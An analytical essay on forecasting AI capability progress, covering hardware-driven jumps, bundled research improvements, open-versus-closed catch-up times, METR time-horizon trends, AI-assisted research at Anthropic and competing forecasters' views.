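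New models arrive some time after new hardware. When the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis compared GB200 racks with H100s, it found that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the new racks, because the software was immature and the machines were unreliable. It expected developers to design later models around the larger memory. A jump in hardware may therefore lead to a jump in model size, but after a delay that differs between companies.

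### Saving up changes

Even developers who have the chips test changes on small models first, because a large run is expensive and a bad choice of design or data can waste it. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted by Transformer that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to the large run.

Saving up changes can produce a jump even when research progresses smoothly. Suppose a team finds one improvement every two months, and each one cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 1.2. If the gains are independent, the six improvements found in a year multiply to about 3. A team that waits a year for its next pretraining run would then show a threefold gain all at once, instead of six smaller gains in separate releases.

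K3 fits this pattern fairly well. It came out about a year after K2, and Ho and colleagues estimated that a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.8. Moonshot reports a factor of 2.5 for K3's combined changes, so the gain may have been large for a single release but normal for a year of research. The comparison is rough because Moonshot produced the 2.5 figure itself.

Alibaba seems to work in a similar way, but shows some of the changes early. According to NVIDIA, Alibaba released the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026 as a preview of the coming Qwen4 architecture, so developers could experiment with it. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp similarly previewed sparse attention before V4.

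A jump in compute can disappoint if it comes without enough tested improvements. xAI's Grok 4 had an unusually large pretraining run, but reviewers didn't find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result, because money is easier to get than better algorithms. That is one outsider's opinion, and the models also differed in their post-training.

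Direct evidence for bundling is scarce because developers seldom publish how much each change contributed at full scale. If tests showed that one change accounted for most of V4's or K3's gain, the idea that many small improvements had built up would look much weaker.

### New training methods

A new method can also start a period of rapid gains, as reinforcement learning for reasoning did with o1. Developers use little compute on the method at first, so they can increase it many times at little cost. Competitors then work out how the method works.

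In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three such periods. For each period, they compare the leading closed models with open ones on tests prominent at the time. They set the best result of the period to 100, scale the others to it and average across the tests.

| Period | Examples of tests | Closed model to match | First open model to match it | Time taken |
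|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | School maths (GSM8K), short programs (HumanEval), trivia (TriviaQA), MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | o1-preview | R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, since 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus (web research), τ³-banking (customer service), DeepSWE (software) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

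"Agentic" here means working through a long task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The 17 months start from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with every period, and they call the trend remarkably consistent.

Three catch-up times are too few to establish a trend, and each depends on the choice of models. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, so an earlier, weaker open model may already have caught up. In the agentic period, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 is the reference, the last catch-up time is about 30% shorter than the one before, rather than half as long.

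The choice of tests is a more serious problem. Cloutier and colleagues chose tests by "a combination of personal taste and popularity" and replaced them at the start of each period because the old ones had become too easy. New tests are usually hard for existing models and suited to what the newest ones do well, so they tend to show a large gap at the start of a period and a smaller one later, even if capability improves smoothly. The scaling also changes, so the initial gaps of 35.8 points in the first period and 12.1 in the second aren't directly comparable.

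Developers can also train on tasks that resemble public tests. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their agentic tests, but they still prefer to use Fable.

Epoch's capabilities index supports a break in the trend at the start of the reasoning period, but not at the start of the agentic period. Some of the change in the agentic period may have been in the product built around the model. Cloutier and colleagues themselves attribute part of Anthropic's lead to its programming tool, Claude Code. The index might also miss a real change if it includes too few long tasks.

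### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A new pretraining run doesn't guarantee a jump. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. GPT-5 followed in August and performed better on many useful tasks, although it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

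Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to new post-training methods for reasoning. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch estimates that the new methods then let them reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could now cost $20 million to pretrain and the same $2 million to post-train. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

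OpenAI could presumably have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because OpenAI needed suitable training tasks and each reinforcement learning experiment requires more compute on a larger model. Anthropic's models were ahead in programming, and a smaller model let OpenAI release something better sooner. It would also have been cheaper to run, though Epoch is unsure how much this mattered.

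The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once we include the experiments.

This way of avoiding larger pretraining runs can't last long. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months. Tripling post-training compute from there would nearly double the total cost. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good data or training tasks prevented it.

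### What OpenAI's releases may conceal

If GPT-5 was built on a smaller model, it may not have needed a new base model. Outside observers have tried to work out which OpenAI models share a base model, using prices, knowledge cutoffs (the date a model's training data ends) and tests of what each model has memorized. In the most detailed reconstruction, every flagship from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 came from one pretraining run, with newer data added along the way. These releases span a year and a half and include o3, so if this reconstruction is right, some of the largest gains on Epoch's index came without a new base model.

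The next table gives the later part of the sequence. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, for reading and then for writing.

| Model | Price | Knowledge cutoff | Likely base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.25 / 10 | September 2024 | GPT-4o's |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.75 / 14 | August 2025 | New and larger |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.75 / 14 | August 2025 | GPT-5.2's |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.50 / 15 | August 2025 | GPT-5.2's |
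| GPT-5.5 | 5 / 30 | December 2025 | New and larger again |

In the memory test, models answer questions about deaths in successive months. Models that share a pretraining run should have similar patterns of strong and weak months. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all do poorly on late 2023. GPT-5.2 doesn't have this dip, but it does badly on mid-2024 to mid-2025, which is before its stated cutoff.

The reconstruction also includes a theory that OpenAI's release policy is to give each new base model only enough reinforcement learning to overtake the previous model, then add more in later updates. By the time the next base model is ready, the updated old model would be almost as good. Users would see steady, modest improvements even though the base models differed a great deal.

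OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. Sam Altman wrote in a memo that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud, which became GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called it a new pretraining run. The claims about the earlier models remain inferences, and critics have raised several objections:

- Many observers believed that GPT-5.5 was the first new base since GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 was better than GPT-5.1 at some things and worse at others, which could also result from heavy reinforcement learning on the old base.
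- A price can rise for other reasons. GPT-5.4 accepts more than twice as much text at once as GPT-5.2, which may explain its higher price.
- The memory test combines what a model knows with its willingness to give a date. GPT-5.2's poor results before its cutoff might reflect a fault in later training.
- GPT-5.5 may have had more post-training than the theory assumes. OpenAI could have trained it to imitate specialised versions of GPT-5.4, much as DeepSeek trained V4 from specialists, and this can be quick.

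The evidence that models up to GPT-5.1 share a base seems fairly good, since similar gaps in memory are unlikely to arise by chance. It is less certain that GPT-5.2 has a new base. The evidence that OpenAI deliberately limits the first round of reinforcement learning is weaker still, because a company rushing to release a new base would produce the same pattern.

Epoch's index gives a rough check on how well the policy hides the jumps. The usual rate in the last column is again 14 points a year.

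| Change | Likely kind | Days | Rise | Rise at the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro | New base | 65 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro | Same base | 84 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | New base | 49 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

The two likely changes of base model brought nearly twice the usual gain, while the updates in between were close to the trend. This suggests that OpenAI's releases make the jumps harder to see but don't remove them. However, the differences are only one or two points, which is within the scores' margin of error.

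The theory also predicted that updates on GPT-5.5's base would soon become considerably stronger. GPT-5.6 was out by August 2026, but in mid-August Claude Fable 5 still had the highest score on Epoch's index, less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro. So the gain on this index was small, unless Epoch had not yet scored the best version of GPT-5.6.

More frequent releases make each jump smaller. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the early period to 120 in the reasoning period and 51 in the agentic period. At 14 points a year, models released 213 days apart would differ by about 8 points, and models released 51 days apart by about 2.

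Holding a model back can make the jump to it larger. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, and Anthropic may have waited about 114 days to release Fable. If a company delays every model equally, the gaps between releases stay the same, so a jump grows only when one delay is unusually long and more progress accumulates before the release.

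### Which causes fit the open families

These explanations are easier to test on published base models, which best fit the explanation that a trained model is difficult to change. DeepSeek's base model hardly improved between V3 and V3.2, but its score for obscure facts nearly doubled in the much larger V4-Pro. K2.5, a substantial retraining of K2's base, is the main exception.

Access to the largest training systems explains much less. DeepSeek used about 10^25 operations to pretrain V4-Pro, by the 6ND count. If GPT-4's 25,000 chips ran at 40% of their peak speed for 95 days, its training took about 2.5 × 10^25. On these estimates, V4-Pro took less than half the compute that OpenAI had used in 2022. V4-Flash also improved on V3.2 with a smaller pretraining run than V3's. DeepSeek's jump therefore didn't require a record-sized system, though export controls or cost may have limited what it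 could attempt.

The step in memory is a more plausible cause. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each just fit in an eight-chip H200 server. K3 has 2.8 trillion and Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, too many for even a B200 server at that precision. NVIDIA has published instructions for running Qwen3.8-Max on a 72-chip GB300 rack, which has plenty of memory for it. The timing fits this explanation, but developers could also have enlarged their models because they had more compute and data.

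Saved-up changes probably account for much of the gain in V4 and K3. V4-Flash is the best evidence, since neither size nor compute can explain its improvement over V3.2. But a new generation doesn't need many design changes, as Qwen2.5 shows.

The reasoning jump clearly came from a new method rather than a new generation. R1 used the same base model as V3 and appeared only four months after o1-preview. Competitors can copy a method much faster than they can build a data centre, so this kind of jump spreads quickly from one model family to another.

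Release policy is least able to obscure whether two models share a base when their parameters are public. Further training usually changes a model's parameters only slightly, so anyone can check by comparing two releases of the same size and design. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Outsiders can't check Qwen4-Max either, because Alibaba has kept this model, its strongest, closed.

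## What ceilings and jumps imply for forecasts

Outsiders seldom know whether a new closed model uses a new base model, how much compute went into it or how near it is to any limit. Forecasters still have to estimate how capable models will be in two or three years, and most reason in one of three ways. Some expect models to reach a ceiling, some extend the trend in past scores, and some try to predict when new hardware, base models and training methods will arrive.

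### The ceiling argument

The ceiling argument has four premises:

1. A model of fixed design and size has a lowest loss that it can't get below.
2. Today's models are already close to it.
3. Becoming more capable requires a lower loss.
4. Developers have no larger or better design on the way.

If all four premises are true, progress stalls. The first is well supported, because a model's size limits how low its loss can go. The second is roughly right for small models with very long training runs, and perhaps for some large ones. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token. Under the 2024 Chinchilla constants, a dense model of that size trained on 33 trillion tokens could lower its loss by at most about 0.024 nats with more data.

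The best objection is that post-training can make a model much more capable without lowering its pretraining loss, as when DeepSeek trained R1 from its V3 base model.

The ScaleRL curves suggest that post-training has limits too, so each base model probably has some limit on its finished performance, even if nobody knows where it is. But that limit applies only to that base model. To predict that the whole field will stall, a forecaster must also assume that nothing larger or better is coming, and in 2026 alone DeepSeek and Moonshot each released a larger model with a new design. Anyone who expects this to stop needs evidence about chips, money or research, and the floor of an existing model isn't evidence about any of these.

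### The trend argument

People who extend the trend line rely on three premises:

1. Frontier scores have risen at a steady rate through several changes of design and method.
2. New designs and methods will keep coming at about the same pace.
3. A given rise in the score will mean as much in future as it did in the past.

This argument is attractive because the forecaster doesn't need to know what the next method will be. The best objection is that each method behind the trend line eventually stops producing gains. Developers kept the line straight by finding a new method before that happened, and by spending rapidly growing budgets on each one. OpenAI could increase its reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold because it started with so little, and it can't do that again.

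The usual reply is that people could have raised this objection at every earlier point on the trend line. In late 2024, many people thought progress had stalled because developers had released no models with much more pretraining compute than GPT-4. Reasoning models then raised the record faster than before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no slowdown in its data and explains that if someone fits an S-shaped curve to data from before a slowdown, tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

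That shows only that forecasters can't locate a ceiling from the data, and there might still be one. The reply is strongest for short forecasts. Progress over the next year depends mostly on methods and data centres that developers already have under way, but progress over the next ten years would need several methods that nobody has thought of yet.

### The jump argument

Some forecasters prefer to predict the inputs:

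1. Progress depends mainly on a few inputs that arrive at particular times, such as large clusters, new base models and new training methods.
2. Forecasters can estimate when these will arrive.
3. They can also estimate how much each will add.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the hardware behind language models, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, used 8 to 15 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. He thinks models trained between 2028 and 2030 on two-gigawatt systems of Nvidia's Rubin chips might use 900 times as much as GPT-4. He expects growth to slow after that unless an AI company starts earning about a trillion dollars a year, which could pay for one more jump in compute by the mid-2030s.

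The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how much such steps lower the loss. When a developer splits the compute well between model size and data, the 2024 constants imply that ten times as much compute removes about a third of the loss above E, and 900 times as much removes about 70%. The law doesn't predict how much more useful the model would be.

The best objection to forecasting jumps is that it is hard to predict when new methods will arrive. Data centres take years to build, so forecasters can anticipate new computing capacity, but few people outside OpenAI could have said when reasoning models would appear. The size of the gain is also hard to predict, as GPT-4.5 showed.

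A forecaster can assign dates to new computing clusters and probabilities to new methods. Reasoning training is arguably the only method since GPT-4 that has clearly changed the rate of progress. If such methods arrive at random about once every four years, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 39%. One event is very little evidence for a rate, so the chance could easily be 20% or 70%. Even this rough estimate is better than assuming no new method will arrive, as forecasts based only on hardware implicitly do.

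### How jumps mislead a fitted trend

If progress comes in jumps, the fitted rate depends on which releases the forecaster includes. Suppose that a model family has these scores at six-month intervals:

50, 51, 52, 61, 62, 63, 72

The family gains one point with each update and nine with each new generation. Over the full three years it gains about 7 points a year. The table shows the scores a forecaster would predict for month 60 by fitting a straight line to different parts of the record. If the pattern continues, the actual score that month will be 84.

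| Months used in the fit | Fitted rate per year | Forecast for month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 2 | 60 |
| 12 to 24 | 10 | 93 |
| 18 to 30 | 2 | 68 |
| 0 to 36 | 7 | 84 |

A forecaster who fits a line to the first year sees only updates and concludes that progress is slow, while one who starts just before a jump concludes that it is very fast. Both lines may seem to fit well, and the first fits perfectly because all three of its points lie on it.

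A longer record helps if it contains several jumps of the same kind. But forecasting from it still means assuming that jumps will keep arriving at the old rate, and curve fitting can't check that assumption. If the rise from 52 to 61 came from a method that can be introduced only once, the right forecast is much lower than 84.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure of task length shows the same problem in real data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's results:

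success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, 80% of 3-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks. A time horizon measures difficulty in units of human labour. It isn't the length of time a model can work alone, as METR (2026) warns in a January post on the limits of the measure.

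In another January post, METR (2026) reports results on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table shows METR's doubling times for three starting dates. The last column extrapolates each trend from Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025, with a time horizon of 320 minutes) to tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours).

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks |
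|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

Changing the starting date moves the forecast by 17 months, and changing the set of tasks also affects it. On the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set made the trend line steeper, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

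Part of the recent rapid progress may also come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so the models that followed it crossed this easy stretch.

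We can check how much this matters by using only models beyond it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 113 days, which is slower than the rate since 2024 but still much faster than the rate for the full series. Two models are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the acceleration isn't only an effect of the scale.

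### The correction and the limits of the tasks

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The fitting program had penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow and moved the 50% point of the strongest models towards longer tasks. The correction lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or four weeks of progress at the fastest rate in the table, so the correction hardly affects the choice between a fast and a slow trend.

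The small number of long tasks is a bigger problem. None took longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took at least 8 hours and used estimates for the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks but only 7 hours without the ones METR had made public. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems.

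Near the edge of the task set, better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the program could fit a steeper curve, which reached 50% success at a shorter task length. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

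METR released a new set of results on 20 November 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

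This gives the January trends a rough test. Astra came out about nine months after Opus 4.5. Over that period, the 196-day line predicts a time horizon of 14 hours, and the 89-day line predicts 49 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the 89-day line was much closer. The test isn't conclusive, because METR added longer and more open-ended tasks between the two measurements. Opus 4.5's 95% interval also extended up to 729 minutes, and starting from that upper limit, even the 196-day line would predict 33 hours.

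### A jump or a steeper line at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic raises the same question about whether a fast recent stretch is a new trend. Its main result, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

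dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that a different story also fits. In this version, progress jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a line of models above its Opus line, and then continued at 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are later or earlier checkpoints of models already on the chart. If so, there is less independent evidence for a steep line than the number of points suggests.

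METR's line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies a rate of about 15 before the change. Over the next two years, METR's version would add 58 points, dprkay's about 50, and a single jump followed by a return to the old rate about 31. The first two forecasts are close, so the forecast depends mainly on whether the rate has changed at all. thezvi thinks a single jump was a reasonable reading of the public models alone, but the newer unreleased models don't fit it.

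Forecasts depend on the cause of a speed-up as much as on its rate. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster, so forecasters who look only at computing clusters could miss the current speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of it comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted. If AI assistance is the cause, each better model could speed up work on the next, and a straight-line forecast would underestimate progress.

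This is hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. Staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured doubling in progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

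Other companies may not have sped up as much. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole frontier. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Their finding can be compatible with METR's, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without its training compute growing faster.

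### Whether the trend applies to real work

Extrapolating a benchmark trend is useful only if the score keeps its meaning, and Naam thinks it doesn't. He compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with records of how researchers at OpenAI and Google use AI agents. At an 80% success rate, the agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds the OpenAI figure has grown much more slowly since June than the forecasts implied.

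OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. As a rough check, the table applies METR's curve to these figures, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
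| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% agrees with Naam's, though partly by luck, because he adjusted his for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The 50% time horizon, however, doubled every five months. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. Naam is therefore right that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks that agents can be trusted with, but progress on real tasks looks slow or fast depending on the success rate chosen. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the gain.

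The gaps are larger on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hardest to apply to tasks like these, because no program can check the answer. To predict when AI will automate research, a forecaster therefore has to estimate progress in judgement separately, without a long record to extrapolate from.

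### Where forecasters disagree

Toby Ord accepts that the scaling laws may continue to hold. But he thinks the growth of frontier pretraining compute has slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold, and he doubts the practical value of each further tenfold increase. He estimates that these two factors together have roughly halved pretraining's contribution to progress since the years before GPT-4, though he accepts that the slump may be temporary.

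To measure how much of the gain from reasoning training depends on longer answers, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier Claude model he took to be its base. On a set of hard maths problems, training added 6 points at the same answer length, and allowing answers up to 30 times as long added another 28. Longer answers accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of AIME. The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't show whether later training made shorter answers better too.

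Nesov interprets much the same history as a delay. In his view, few models before late 2025 used more pretraining compute to become more capable, because developers were using their advances to cut costs. GPT-4.5 increased pretraining compute about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold between earlier generations, so a modest improvement was to be expected. Ord and Nesov disagree less than they seem to, because Ord is describing what extra pretraining had delivered by early 2026 and Nesov is describing what the hardware will permit by 2030.

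Epoch AI also expects larger training runs to return. Progress on its index has been linear since reasoning models arrived, but faster than before.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, expects the line to bend upwards. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project calling METR's time horizons "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, wrote after the Anthropic study that he again expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI systems would improve their successors faster and faster, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi finds this too confident and puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

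The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible by 2030.

| Forecaster | Premise rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | New methods will keep supplying gains at the old pace | Each gain needs far more compute, in training or in use |
| Vladimir Nesov | No larger design is coming | Hardware already planned allows much larger models by 2030 |
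| Epoch AI | Progress has followed one steady line | Reasoning models changed the rate |
| AI Futures Project | New methods will arrive at a constant pace | AI will speed up research on AI |
| Naam | A given rise in score keeps its meaning | Agents do much worse on real research tasks |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None outright | The evidence leaves all three outcomes open |

None of these forecasters relies on the full ceiling argument. Even Ord, the most doubtful about scaling, predicts only that gains will become expensive, not that they will stop.

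### Observations that should change a forecast

An observation should change a forecast only if the competing views predicted different things. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to steady progress and to a slowdown. She thinks the next base model has an 80% chance of raising the record on Epoch's index by at least 3 points if progress is steady, and a 30% chance if it is slowing. Her confidence in steady progress should go from 50% to 73% if the record rises by at least 3 points, and to 22% if it doesn't. In practice her confidence should change less, because the index can be wrong by a point or two.

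| Observation | Change to the forecast | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A new base model predicts private text clearly better than the old one | Raise it, and expect later updates to add more | Whether the comparison allows for different tokenizers |
| A much larger base model brings little improvement | Expect less from the next clusters | Whether the developer has finished its post-training |
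| A reinforcement-learning curve flattens | Expect smaller updates until the next base model | Whether new questions or a better recipe raise it again |
| A developer opens a large cluster late | Move its next jump back by about the same time | Whether it can train at another site |
| A new method greatly improves an old base model | Raise the forecast for competitors too, since methods spread quickly | Whether the gains extend beyond maths and code |
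| Several releases stay off the trend line | Change the long-run rate | Whether they do so on more than one measure |
| Agents become reliable on real research tasks | Give more weight to acceleration | Whether researchers are still assigning tasks of the same difficulty |

Base models used to be the hardest of these to observe, at least in closed families, but that may be changing. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models improved over time, asked other developers to do the same and proposed using this measure to track the pace of progress. Such a series would show a jump between base models even if the company spread the benefits over several releases. It would show little of the gains from post-training, so forecasters would need to measure those separately.

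A flattening reinforcement-learning curve is an early sign that gains are about to end, because these curves level off abruptly. With the steepness that Khatri and colleagues found, a developer could notice this about two doublings of compute ahead. Outsiders usually see only the finished models, so their first sign may be an update that improves less than the last one.

A late cluster is the observation most easily misread, because it can look like slower progress. In the family that scored 50, 51, 52, 61, 62, 63 and 72, suppose the last generation had arrived six months late and the developer had released another small update in its place. The score at month 36 would have been 64 instead of 72, and a line fitted to all seven scores would have risen by about 5 points a year instead of 7. A forecaster who saw only the scores would have concluded that progress was slowing. If they had known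 about the late cluster, they would have changed the date of the next jump and kept the same long-run rate.
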